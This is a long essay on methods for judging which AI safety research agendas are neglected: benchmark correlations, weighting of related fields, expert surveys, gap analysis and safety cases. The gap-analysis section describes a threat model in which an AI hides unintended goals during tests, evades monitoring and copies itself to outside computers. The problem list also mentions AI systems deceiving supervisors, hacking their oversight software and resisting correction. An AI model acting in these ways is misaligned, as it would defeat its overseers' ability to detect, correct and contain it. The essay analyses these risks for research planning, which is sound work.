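About half the benchmarks had a high correlation, but the choice of metric matters. The Brier score, one of the two calibration measures, combines calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its confidence is no better calibrated. On robustness, more capable models coped better with confusing text but not with jailbreaks.

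A high correlation can mean that capability research is solving the problem, in which case every company that trains a better model adds to the effort. It can also mean that the benchmark doesn't measure the problem, in which case research that raises the score should get a weight near zero. For example, QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. A better reader scores higher, but this doesn't show that people could supervise a system that reads better than they do. The assessor can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, so the three questions about content have to come first.

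Ren and colleagues recommend leaving problems that are highly correlated with general capabilities to capability researchers and working on those that will persist as models improve. They also point out that people often count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. An assessor should therefore apply the same tests to labelled work, and may need to weight some of it below 1.

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' own summary, a reader objected that newer, more capable models have probably also had more safety training, which could explain their better scores. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may change with new training methods, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will persist. They thought the method worked best when all the models had similar training.

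Later work confirms part of the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, and so did rankings on bias benchmarks. The main exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other.

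Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the answer can depend on the metric and the number of models. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model judged correctly correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An assessor who runs this test on a handful of models could easily get the wrong answer.

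Waiting for better models may make some problems worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

The capability test doesn't help with the three running examples. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmark, and none of their benchmarks covers agent foundations or interactions between AI systems. An assessor has to rely on the questions about content for all three.

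### Giving the work a weight

Few fields are either fully relevant or useless, so the assessor can give each related researcher a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

weighted effort = dedicated researchers + *w* × related researchers

The example below is invented, with 20 dedicated researchers and 400 in a related field.

| Weight | What it assumes | Weighted effort | Increase from one more dedicated researcher | Score on 80,000 Hours' scale |
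|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The related work doesn't help | 20 | 5% | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 related researchers equal one dedicated researcher | 40 | 2.5% | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | Two related researchers equal one dedicated researcher | 220 | 0.45% | 7.3 |

Because the related field is 20 times as large as the dedicated one, even a weight of 0.05 doubles the effort, and a weight of 0.5 makes it 11 times as large. In general, the related field contributes as much as the dedicated one when *w* equals the number of dedicated researchers divided by the number of related ones.

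The weight given to research without a safety label matters especially for very small agendas. Dedicated agent foundations organisations together have about 8 FTE. If 800 academics (another invented number) in decision theory, logic and economics work on related questions, a weight of only 0.01 each doubles the count. Interpretability already has so many researchers that adding academics won't change whether it counts as neglected.

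An assessor has to use the same total when estimating tractability. With a weight of 0.5, doubling the effort means adding the equivalent of 220 dedicated researchers rather than 20. An assessor who guesses what 20 more people would achieve and then divides by 220 will make the problem look much less promising than it is.

The weight also affects the value of persuading someone to change fields. A researcher who switches from related to dedicated work adds 1 − *w*, because they were already contributing *w*. The switch adds 0.95 of a dedicated researcher at the middle weight and 0.5 at the highest.

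The assessor should count related work either for every problem in a comparison or for none. Commenters on the 2020 essay pointed out that most problems have a large related field. For example, many academics study animals, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Counting related work for only one problem makes it look less neglected than the others for no good reason.

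### Defending the weight

An assessor can estimate a weight by reading a random sample of papers from the related field. Suppose 5 out of 50 pass the three content tests, and the assessor judges each to be half as useful as a dedicated paper. The weight is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With such a small sample, the true share of relevant papers could be from about 3% to 22%. For the 400 related researchers, this gives a total effort of 27 to 64, a much narrower range than 20 to 220. Two people should judge the papers separately, ideally one from each field.

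The assessor can also check which unlabelled papers the dedicated researchers use. A paper counts as used if they rely on its method, data, code or proof, but not if they only mention it in the introduction. Suppose the related field published 1,000 papers in two years and dedicated researchers used 40 of them. If each used paper counts as much as a dedicated one, the weight for the field's papers is 0.04. This is crude, because one method that everybody adopts may be worth more than the other 39 papers together.

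Citations would have given related work on interpretability too little weight, because safety researchers didn't know about some of the most relevant work. To check for this, the assessor can ask a few academics to read recent papers by dedicated researchers and list earlier results that would have saved those researchers time. If the list is long, the related field deserves more weight than its citations suggest, and paying someone to bring the two groups together may achieve more than hiring another researcher.

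## Asking researchers what is undervalued

A funder can't tell from counts of people, money and papers whether a problem should get more effort. Researchers are the most likely to know, and several groups have surveyed or interviewed them since 2023. The answers depend heavily on who took part and how they understood the question.

### A ranking of research topics

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed survey, aiming to show funders which technical work would reduce risk the most. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on the survey's 105 topics, and 53 answered. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the topics in them. Each topic had about five raters on average.

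Raters scored their agreement with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the topic's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings for each statement.

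| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 | 1 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 | 8 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 | 13 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 53 |
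| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (finding concepts and algorithms inside a model) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 | 60 |

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities ranked high, and every topic in the multi-agent category was in the top 30. Two topics on mechanism design, which a broad definition of multi-agent safety would include, ranked only 56th and 64th. Most theory topics ranked low. Topics in the mathematics of deep learning took the last three places, and the two topics closest to agent foundations ranked 53rd and 59th.

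The top-ranked topic, forecasting new capabilities, received only three ratings for importance, all of them 5s. A fourth rating of 3 would have lowered its average to 4.5 and left it tied for fourth. The published list of the 15 most promising topics is supposed to include only those that average at least 4 on both questions, but two of the listed topics average below 4 on tractability, and two others that qualify are missing.

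The low scores for agent foundations come from more people, though not necessarily specialists. Decision theory and embedded agency shared a category with formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and control theory, so researchers from the latter two fields probably rated the first two as well.

An average can also hide disagreement. Raters disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and the variance of 2.95 was among the largest in the survey. If five of the seven raters had agreed or strongly agreed that it was important and two had strongly disagreed, the average and variance would match the published figures exactly. A funder might reasonably prefer a topic that most raters consider vital to one that everyone finds mildly useful, but the promise score doesn't distinguish them.

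### What the $10 million question already includes

A fixed sum increases the number of researchers by a much larger percentage in a small field. At the costs assumed earlier for theoretical work, $10 million over two years would pay for about 23 more people in agent foundations, where McAleese counted 8, nearly quadrupling the field. At the higher cost of experiments on large models, it would pay for 10 more in interpretability, where he counted 122, an increase of about 8%.

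The survey's tractability question therefore measures progress per dollar, which is the everyday sense of tractability. A well-informed rater's answer already reflects how many people work on the topic, so the promise score needs no separate factor for neglectedness.

This only works if the raters know how crowded each topic is, and the survey didn't tell them. Raters may have given agent foundations low tractability scores because they think even a much larger group would make little progress, because they overestimated the field's size, or because they doubted theorists could show measurable advances within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. For example, controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. They suggest that topics like this may need larger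 and longer programmes.

The scores also can't show how much better one topic is than another. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, but the value of a dollar spent on different topics could easily differ by more than that. A rater could strongly agree that a topic is important whether it might prevent 200 deaths or human extinction, and multiplying the answers doesn't recover the difference.

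### Topics with too few raters

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 topics out of the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. This is a sensible precaution against unreliable averages but a bad way to look for neglected areas, because a topic that few people work on will usually have few people qualified to rate it. Suppose eight people work on a topic and all are invited to take the survey. If each has a one in ten chance of answering and nobody else rates the topic, the chance of getting at least three raters is about 4%.

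A topic that few experts rated isn't necessarily neglected. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues dropped every topic in fairness, privacy, ethics, accountability and the safety of systems other than language models because they had too few ratings. Fairness and privacy are established academic fields, so their absence probably reflects the sample more than neglect. The researchers invited roughly equal numbers of experts for each category, but the responses were much less even. In February 2025 they contacted another 45 people in the categories with the fewest responses, but still didn't get enough.

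Two of the dropped topics should interest anyone looking for neglected problems: how to evaluate whether AI can automate AI research, and how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. An assessor could treat the whole list of 29 as candidates and count the researchers working on each. The respondents also suggested 16 directions that weren't in the survey, and these deserve the same check.

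### Researchers rating their own fields

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one topic 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that there are many good opportunities, but the ratings may partly reflect respondents' favorable views of the fields they chose to work in. The survey team had hoped to spread this bias evenly by asking everyone to stick to their own expertise, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous.

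Even if every respondent was equally biased, comparing the ratings of multi-agent security and embedded agency would largely mean comparing two groups of people, because few respondents rated both. One group may be more optimistic or more generous with high scores. Comparisons within a category, such as validating interpretability methods versus analysing features and circuits, are safer because many of the same people rated all of its topics.

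### The leaders' survey of February 2026

Power concentration, one of the dropped topics, came up again a year later in a survey of people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival or future. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They published the answers of 59 attendees who agreed to share them.

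The highest average, +0.78, was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by a misaligned AI system, the traditional concern of alignment research, averaged −0.14. The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. If everyone had picked three fields at random, it would have got about 21%. Advocacy and policy were among the top choices.

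One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook that he thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. In widely read memos for the event, prominent members of the community and others had urged more work on AI-enabled takeover. Polling the attendees afterwards and reporting that the field's leaders agreed would then mostly amplify already influential views. Another critic named several groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who study multi-agent safety. An attendee thought that about half of the groups the critic had named were decently represented.

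An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the memos had mattered less. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and memos on the risks of aligned AI had received many votes. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data. A record of when each person answered and what they had read by then would have settled much of the argument.

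A bigger problem for anyone using the numbers is that respondents may have read "on the current margin" differently. The first critic guessed that some imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to take resources from something. Two people with identical priorities could then rate misaligned takeover differently, one at +1 and the other at −1. One respondent wrote that all the risks deserved much more support, so the answers were about which seemed most neglected.

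The 0.92-point gap between the two kinds of takeover is more informative than the minus sign, because someone who wanted more of everything would have raised both scores. An assessor who had the individual answers could also subtract each person's average across all the risks, which would leave only their relative priorities.

Attendees might also consider misalignment the largest risk but have given it a negative score because they think it already gets most of the money. The average also hides a split by forecast. Attendees who expected AI to be capable of over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Someone whose forecast has moved from 2035 to 2030 since February may have changed their answer too.

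None of this helps a funder choose between interpretability, multi-agent safety and agent foundations, because the survey treated technical safety research as one field.

### Does poor coverage favour neglected approaches?

An older survey did ask about technical approaches. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. But they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

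AE Studio concluded that neglected approaches are very much worth pursuing. The company acknowledges that it has an interest in this conclusion, because it works on such approaches and expects them to fall mostly under theory, an unpopular category. That is a reason to check the argument, which has a gap.

If coverage is poor, some plausible approaches have few or no researchers. But an extra researcher wouldn't necessarily achieve more on one of them than on interpretability, because the missing approaches might be worse, or so hard that few people try them. If the field is behind, it could catch up by trying new approaches or by putting more people on its best existing agenda, and the researchers' answers, including their doubts about progress, are compatible with either policy.

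The popularity of interpretability doesn't refute AE Studio either. Respondents rated how promising each direction was, so someone could rate interpretability highest and still think enough people work on it. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

Respondents also predicted how the community as a whole would rate each direction, and their predictions were accurate. If many researchers had privately valued theory more than they thought their colleagues did, the actual ratings would have been higher than the predicted ones. The survey found no sign of such hidden support, at least for the broad groups of approaches it covered.

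AE Studio also asked respondents what was neglected and why, and used a language model to summarise the replies. Some respondents called for more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and some named research on brain-like AI. Ten people independently naming the same specific approach would be better evidence than a hundred agreeing that coverage is poor, and an assessor could count such overlaps because AE Studio published the anonymised replies.

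Readers also argued about the sample. One who had given up on the survey partway through suspected that it mostly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported similar preferences among its applicants and mentors. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from an odd sample, although MATS may draw on much the same community.

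Interviews have similar gaps. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. They were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. Many of them criticised MIRI, then an important centre for agent foundations, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. A low opinion of agent foundations in such a sample therefore comes partly from people who had chosen to work on something else.

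### Wording a better question

It is best to leave the word "neglected" out of the question, because respondents may interpret it differently. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* describes polls in which the public respondents were most divided over the statement that AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering. Some who agreed seemed to compare the researchers' effort with the amount of suffering at stake, while some who disagreed seemed to compare it with how much most people care. CaML also couldn't tell whether people who chose the middle of the scale were neutral or had no idea, so a survey should offer "don't know" as a separate answer.

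The question should also specify a budget. MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* asked 48 experts what they would do over two years with unlimited money and talent, and collected 208 proposals. This is a good way to find ideas others have missed. But the experts didn't have to make trade-offs, so the number of proposals in an area doesn't show whether that area should get the next grant.

A survey for a funder could ask:

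> A funder will spend an extra $10 million over two years on the agendas below. How would you divide it? What is the main reason for your largest amount? If total funding instead stayed the same, would you move $1 million from one agenda to another? If so, from which agenda to which?

The survey should show everyone the same estimates of current staff and spending, so respondents don't have to guess how crowded each agenda is. Their answers then give a direct estimate of where more money would do the most good. The last question requires respondents to make trade-offs with existing work. Asking separately about new money and a fixed total avoids the confusion in the leaders' survey.

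Parts of this have been done before. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to choose their preferred combinations from 27 measures and explain why. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts gave probabilities for different levels of harm. Such probabilities would help with the importance question because they distinguish a small chance of a few hundred deaths from a small chance of extinction.

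Respondents' reasons matter because some add no new evidence. If a respondent would give agent foundations $5 million only because few people work on it, the assessor already knows that from the headcount. It is more useful to learn that a recent proof has made a set of problems easier, or that a good group had to turn away two strong candidates, and the assessor can check both claims.

Finally, the survey should ask respondents which field they work in and report the results by field. In the invented example below, 40 interpretability researchers, 12 multi-agent researchers and 8 people in agent foundations each divide $10 million.

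| Average amount given to | By interpretability researchers (40) | By multi-agent researchers (12) | By agent foundations researchers (8) | Average of all 60 | Average from the other two fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $6M | $2M | $2M | $4.7M | $2M |
| Multi-agent safety | $3M | $7M | $3M | $3.8M | $3M |
| Agent foundations | $1M | $1M | $5M | $1.5M | $1M |

Interpretability comes first in the overall average because two thirds of the respondents work in it, and each of them favoured their own field. Among outsiders, multi-agent safety comes first. A simple average of everyone's answers would therefore tend to favour the agendas that already have the most people, making it a poor way to find neglected ones.

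Specialists know more than outsiders about what the money would buy, so outsiders' views aren't automatically better. If the two groups disagree, the assessor should read their reasons and perhaps see whether the specialists' best arguments change the outsiders' answers.

A larger sample won't fix these problems by itself. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate reflected their opinions. A sample that large is good for learning what the profession thinks, but most AI researchers probably know little about embedded agency. If an agenda has eight full-time researchers, the assessor can interview all of them and a similar number of people from neighbouring fields who have read their work.

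## Comparing the research with the threats

Researchers who say that a topic deserves more money usually have in mind a danger that current work wouldn't prevent. A gap analysis tests that belief directly by comparing the work needed to address a set of threats with the work people are doing.

### The procedure

The assessor lists the threat models and breaks each one into the steps that lead to harm. For each step, the assessor writes down what somebody would have to know or build to stop it, looks for existing work on this, and judges whether that work is good enough. The table shows the results for one threat model, in which an AI system with unintended goals copies itself to computers its developers don't control. The staff numbers are Arb Research's guesses, and the last column gives judgements that a reasonable assessor might make.

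| Step towards harm | What would stop it | Existing work | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Training methods whose effects carry over to new situations | Studies of how narrow training causes broad misbehaviour (10–50 FTE) | No, researchers can produce the failure but can't rule it out |
| The model hides these goals during tests | A way to detect hidden goals | Reading concepts such as deception from internal signals (50–100 FTE) | Unclear, with few confirmed cases of deception to test on |
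| Overseers miss the warning signs in its work | Reliable monitoring | Monitoring the model's written reasoning (10–100 FTE) | Only while the written reasoning matches the real reasoning |
| The model copies itself elsewhere | Tight limits on what it can reach | AI control (5–50 FTE) and ordinary computer security | Depends on how good the model is at hacking |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, but without it the table would show only that somebody is working on each step. For example, Arb Research lists 18 outputs on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, and guesses that 10 to 50 people work on it. Without the last column, the table would show this need as covered. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, reported that removing a dangerous ability entirely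 had so far proved elusive and might damage useful abilities too much to be practical.

A yes-or-no answer is often too crude. UK AISI's alignment team says no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. GPAI Policy Lab's *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research*, based on a note for the French administration, finds the AI companies' current approaches unsatisfactory and calls it speculative whether "safe by design" systems will do better. If both are right, the answer is "no" in nearly every row, which doesn't help a funder choose between the rows.

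It is more useful to estimate how likely each step is to happen despite the existing work, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the four probabilities are 90%, 50%, 50% and 20%, which gives the whole sequence a 4.5% chance. The step with the weakest protection, here the first, isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Research that cut its probability to 80% would lower the total to 4%, while research that cut the last step's probability to 10% would halve the total.

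### Thirteen problems and the agendas that bear on them

Arb Research has already done some of the mapping for the agendas in its 2025 review. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) shows how many agendas bear on each of 13 problems. The problems come from David "davidad" Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), and several concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Dalrymple also explained how his research programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the programme proved feasible.

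| Problem | Agendas | Dalrymple's proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 | Prove limits on how likely the system is to fail |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Have people check formal specifications, not how good a plan looks |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks |
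| A superintelligence can hack the software supervising it | 13 | Prove that the computing environment is secure |
| Systems with different goals all tend to seek power | 8 | Set limited tasks and penalise unnecessary changes to the world |
| A confined system finds a way out | 8 | Restrict what information leaves and who can reach the hardware |
| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 | Use a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button |
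| The route to safety should be fair to everyone | 4 | Search for a bargain among all the people affected |
| Humans can't bargain as equals with superintelligent systems | 3 | Confine the systems and take only plans for limited tasks |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 | Don't use humanlike minds for the most consequential tasks |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Limit computing power worldwide and monitor compliance |
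| Making the world safe requires dangerous capabilities | 1 | Negotiate their use internationally |
| Making the world safe requires plans too complex for people to understand | 0 | Have people check the specification and software check the plan |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 links between agendas and problems, or about 62%. These counts measure the number of agendas rather than the amount of effort, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that people are neglecting a problem. For example, research on how human learning could inform AI has about 4 FTE, and the monitoring of concepts inside models has 50 to 100, but each adds one to the total of 29 for goals that go wrong in new situations.

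*Methodology* describes the links as the reviewers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so an agenda that will almost certainly fail counts as much as a promising one. Some links are also hard to follow. For example, the reviewers connected research on malicious training data to the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. Cleaner data might make that superintelligence a little safer, but it wouldn't keep a reckless competitor from rushing to deploy it.

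Other links are missing from the table. The reviewers gave no problem tags to AI control, although its researchers plan for models that try to deceive their supervisors and escape. They also gave none to iterative alignment, which has more people working on it than any other agenda in the review. Anyone using the table to look for neglect should add these links first.

The comparison also depends on which problems are listed, and this list reflects one view of the field. None of the 13 problems is about ordinary AI systems colluding or destabilising one another, although one concerns superintelligent systems making deals that exclude people. Multi-agent safety therefore can't appear as a gap in this table, however few people work on it.

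### What a zero can mean

At least one agenda in the review addresses plans too complex to understand, despite the zero for that problem. If an AI system proposed a way to protect the world's computer networks from a hostile AI, and nobody could understand the plan, people would have to trust it or do without it. Researchers on "Guaranteed-Safe AI" want systems whose outputs come with a proof, or a calculated probability, that they meet a safety specification. Dalrymple proposed this approach for complex plans, and the review names him among the people working on it. The reviewers linked the agenda to five other problems but not to this one.

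Funding is also available for such work. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* from ARIA, a British government research funder, aims for stronger guarantees over larger systems than a human team could achieve alone. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for ways to assess AI on tasks that people lack the expertise, time or money to judge. The count of zero is therefore largely due to how the problem was labelled. The assessor could restate the problem as "people may have to act on an AI system's plan that they can't check" and search again.

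The original wording also assumes that somebody needs an incomprehensible plan to carry out a pivotal process, a set of actions that moves the world from a dangerous path to a safe one. Many people might reject that premise, including those who expect safety to come from ordinary regulation and gradual technical progress. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch suggested that many people and institutions could bring about such a change together, which might be more feasible than one drastic act. A researcher who agrees might not find this problem useful as a category, even while studying how to check complex plans.

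In other cases, a count is low because technical research can't do much about the problem. Dalrymple's answers to reckless competitors and to the need for dangerous capabilities are both forms of governance, which Arb Research excluded from its review. An assessor who finds only one technical agenda for dangerous capabilities should look for policy work before calling the problem neglected.

Correcting the label doesn't settle whether the work is good enough. One reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that anyone could verify plans for the real world, because a realistic model would have too many states to check. Dalrymple replied that software can group states together and still give sound bounds, but he agreed that existing methods probably wouldn't scale well. He thought the hard part was creating a framework for combining scientific models of the world. A funder who started with the zero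 could then ask the narrower, more useful question of how many people are building such a framework.

### Starting from a developer's plan

A developer's safety plan is another source of needs, because the developer has already decided which threats to prepare for. Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse, where a user gets the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
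- Mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, where harm comes from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems and no single one is at fault.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary testing and gradual deployment to make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide. They still expect much of their technical work to help with structural risks.

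Many of the harms that multi-agent safety researchers study are structural risks in this sense, so the plan points to a possible gap that someone looking only at the 13 problems would miss. The plan doesn't prove that Google DeepMind ignores the subject, since the company also helps fund outside research on multi-agent safety.

The plan also includes little work on agent foundations. Shah and colleagues thought that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They accepted that other approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether those approaches would be ready in time. They also postponed work on the new risks that superintelligence might bring, because they assumed that capabilities would improve without large sudden jumps. An assessor who expects more time, or less warning,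 could reasonably see gaps in the plan that they didn't.

Some of the most useful gaps to find are in the parts of a plan that the developer intends to carry out. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a model's dangerous abilities, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk. Without that research, a company could know that an attack takes 100 hours and still not know whether releasing the model is acceptable.

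### Starting from an argument that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Researchers can also sketch one for a system that doesn't exist yet, using evidence they hope to have later. Every step they can't yet support is a gap.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2025) does this for a training method in which two AI systems debate the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human judge's decision. Its central claim is that this training can put an upper limit on the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned. For that to hold, honest answers have to win debates, training has to make the systems honest rather than merely persuasive, and the systems have to stay honest in use. The first condition fails, for example, if honest debaters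 often lose when the judge can't follow the argument, and the safety case fails with it.

This is easier to work on than "superintelligence can fool human supervisors", because researchers can tell when they have answered it. UK AISI's alignment team sketches safety cases for promising agendas and tries to turn the gaps into well-defined problems for existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this approach, describes breaking a case down into assumptions, experiments and methods to develop, so that many groups can work on the pieces in parallel.

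A safety case sketch can reveal gaps only in the approach it describes. A gap may matter for debate but be irrelevant to a safety case based on AI control, so closing it is worth less if another argument would work as well. The number of open questions is also a poor guide to neglect. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern debate and related ways of supervising capable systems, and that other areas need similar detail.

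Nobody seems to have published a full gap analysis of technical alignment in 2026. The nearest substitute may be the first round of Alignment Project grants, for which UK AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. An assessor could match the 60 winning projects to the programme's published questions and see which questions have no funded project. Some of those questions may have attracted no applications. Others may have attracted only weak ones, since reviewers also judged feasibility and the quality of each team. The list of winners doesn't distinguish these two cases, which call for different responses from a funder.

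### A broad brief that became a narrow one

A full gap analysis takes a lot of work, so people who attempt one often have to narrow it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review AI safety and governance and find neglected interventions. According to its executive summary, the report covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. Dickens had three months, and he narrowed the review to two areas before looking for projects: advocacy about extinction risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals.

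He skipped technical research mainly because he thought it had much more money than policy work. He also thought other people were better placed to find neglected technical ideas and several funders were already looking. But he writes that he made no "serious attempt to estimate the volume of work" in research compared with policy and advocacy. According to the executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, quick estimates put funding for implementation, such as advocacy and communication, below 10% of research funding. A funder who read only the summary could easily give that figure too much weight.

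The report is more informative about the areas that Dickens examined. He lists seven organisations that talk to policymakers about extinction risk from AI, and notes that some of them have at most the equivalent of one full-time person doing it. He found three organisations that draft legislation, one of them mostly defunct, and someone in the field told him that few others did this work. Readers can check these names and add any he missed.

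A scan like this can't show that the areas Dickens chose are more neglected than the ones he left out. He describes the risks of AI-enabled coups, suffering digital minds and a gradual loss of human influence as more neglected than misalignment. He set them aside because he doubted that anyone could solve them before transformative AI arrived, and says the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it. His report also doesn't help a funder choose between interpretability and multi-agent safety, although he acknowledges that some parts of technical research may be underfunded.

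### Problems that are hard to put on a list

The procedure starts with threat models, so it tends to miss problems that nobody can yet describe as a clear route to harm. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the researcher Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and so are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment without noticing it. Dai expects researchers and funders to have trouble recognising illegible problems too, and therefore to neglect them.

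He also argues that work on highly legible problems may do harm. If leaders are delaying deployment until a problem is solved, solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they have overlooked. Explaining an illegible problem so that leaders take it seriously could then be almost as valuable as solving it.

The argument depends on leaders delaying deployment until legible problems are solved. Several readers doubted that they would, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies deploy regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't bring deployment forward, and it makes the deployed system safer. Dai also reports alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that people may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current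 models, before they can make progress on a less legible one. These objections weaken the case against legible work, but illegible problems could still be neglected.

After readers asked for examples, Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years. It includes the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if people are going to rely on them for safety research, and the possibility that attackers will have a lasting advantage over defenders. One reader thought some of the problems were already clear and compelling, while the rest were esoteric and could wait until after someone had built an aligned AI. He hadn't noticed many of the esoteric problems becoming clear and compelling. He also argued that the longer a problem circulates without anyone clearly explaining how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause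 one.

The strength of that inference depends on how hard people have looked for such a story. Not having one would be fairly good evidence that the problem can wait if ten researchers had each spent a month looking, but almost no evidence if nobody had tried in ten years. The same reader suggested recording how long people had spent trying. An assessor could record this for a few candidates that don't fit the list of threats, and ask someone who takes each problem seriously to write the missing threat model.

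The maps of existing work have a similar bias. Arb Research says that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", by which it means problems that people can already write papers about. These can differ from the problems that policymakers find easy to understand. A minister can easily grasp the danger of a small group using AI to seize power, but it is harder to turn into a machine-learning paper. A technical flaw in a training method may be easy to write a paper about but hard to explain to a minister. An assessor should therefore ask both policymakers and researchers which problems are missing from the list, since each group is likely to notice different ones.

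## Telling an overlooked problem from an intractable one

Few people may be working on a problem because it is unimportant or hard. A common mistake is to treat the small number as evidence that the problem matters.

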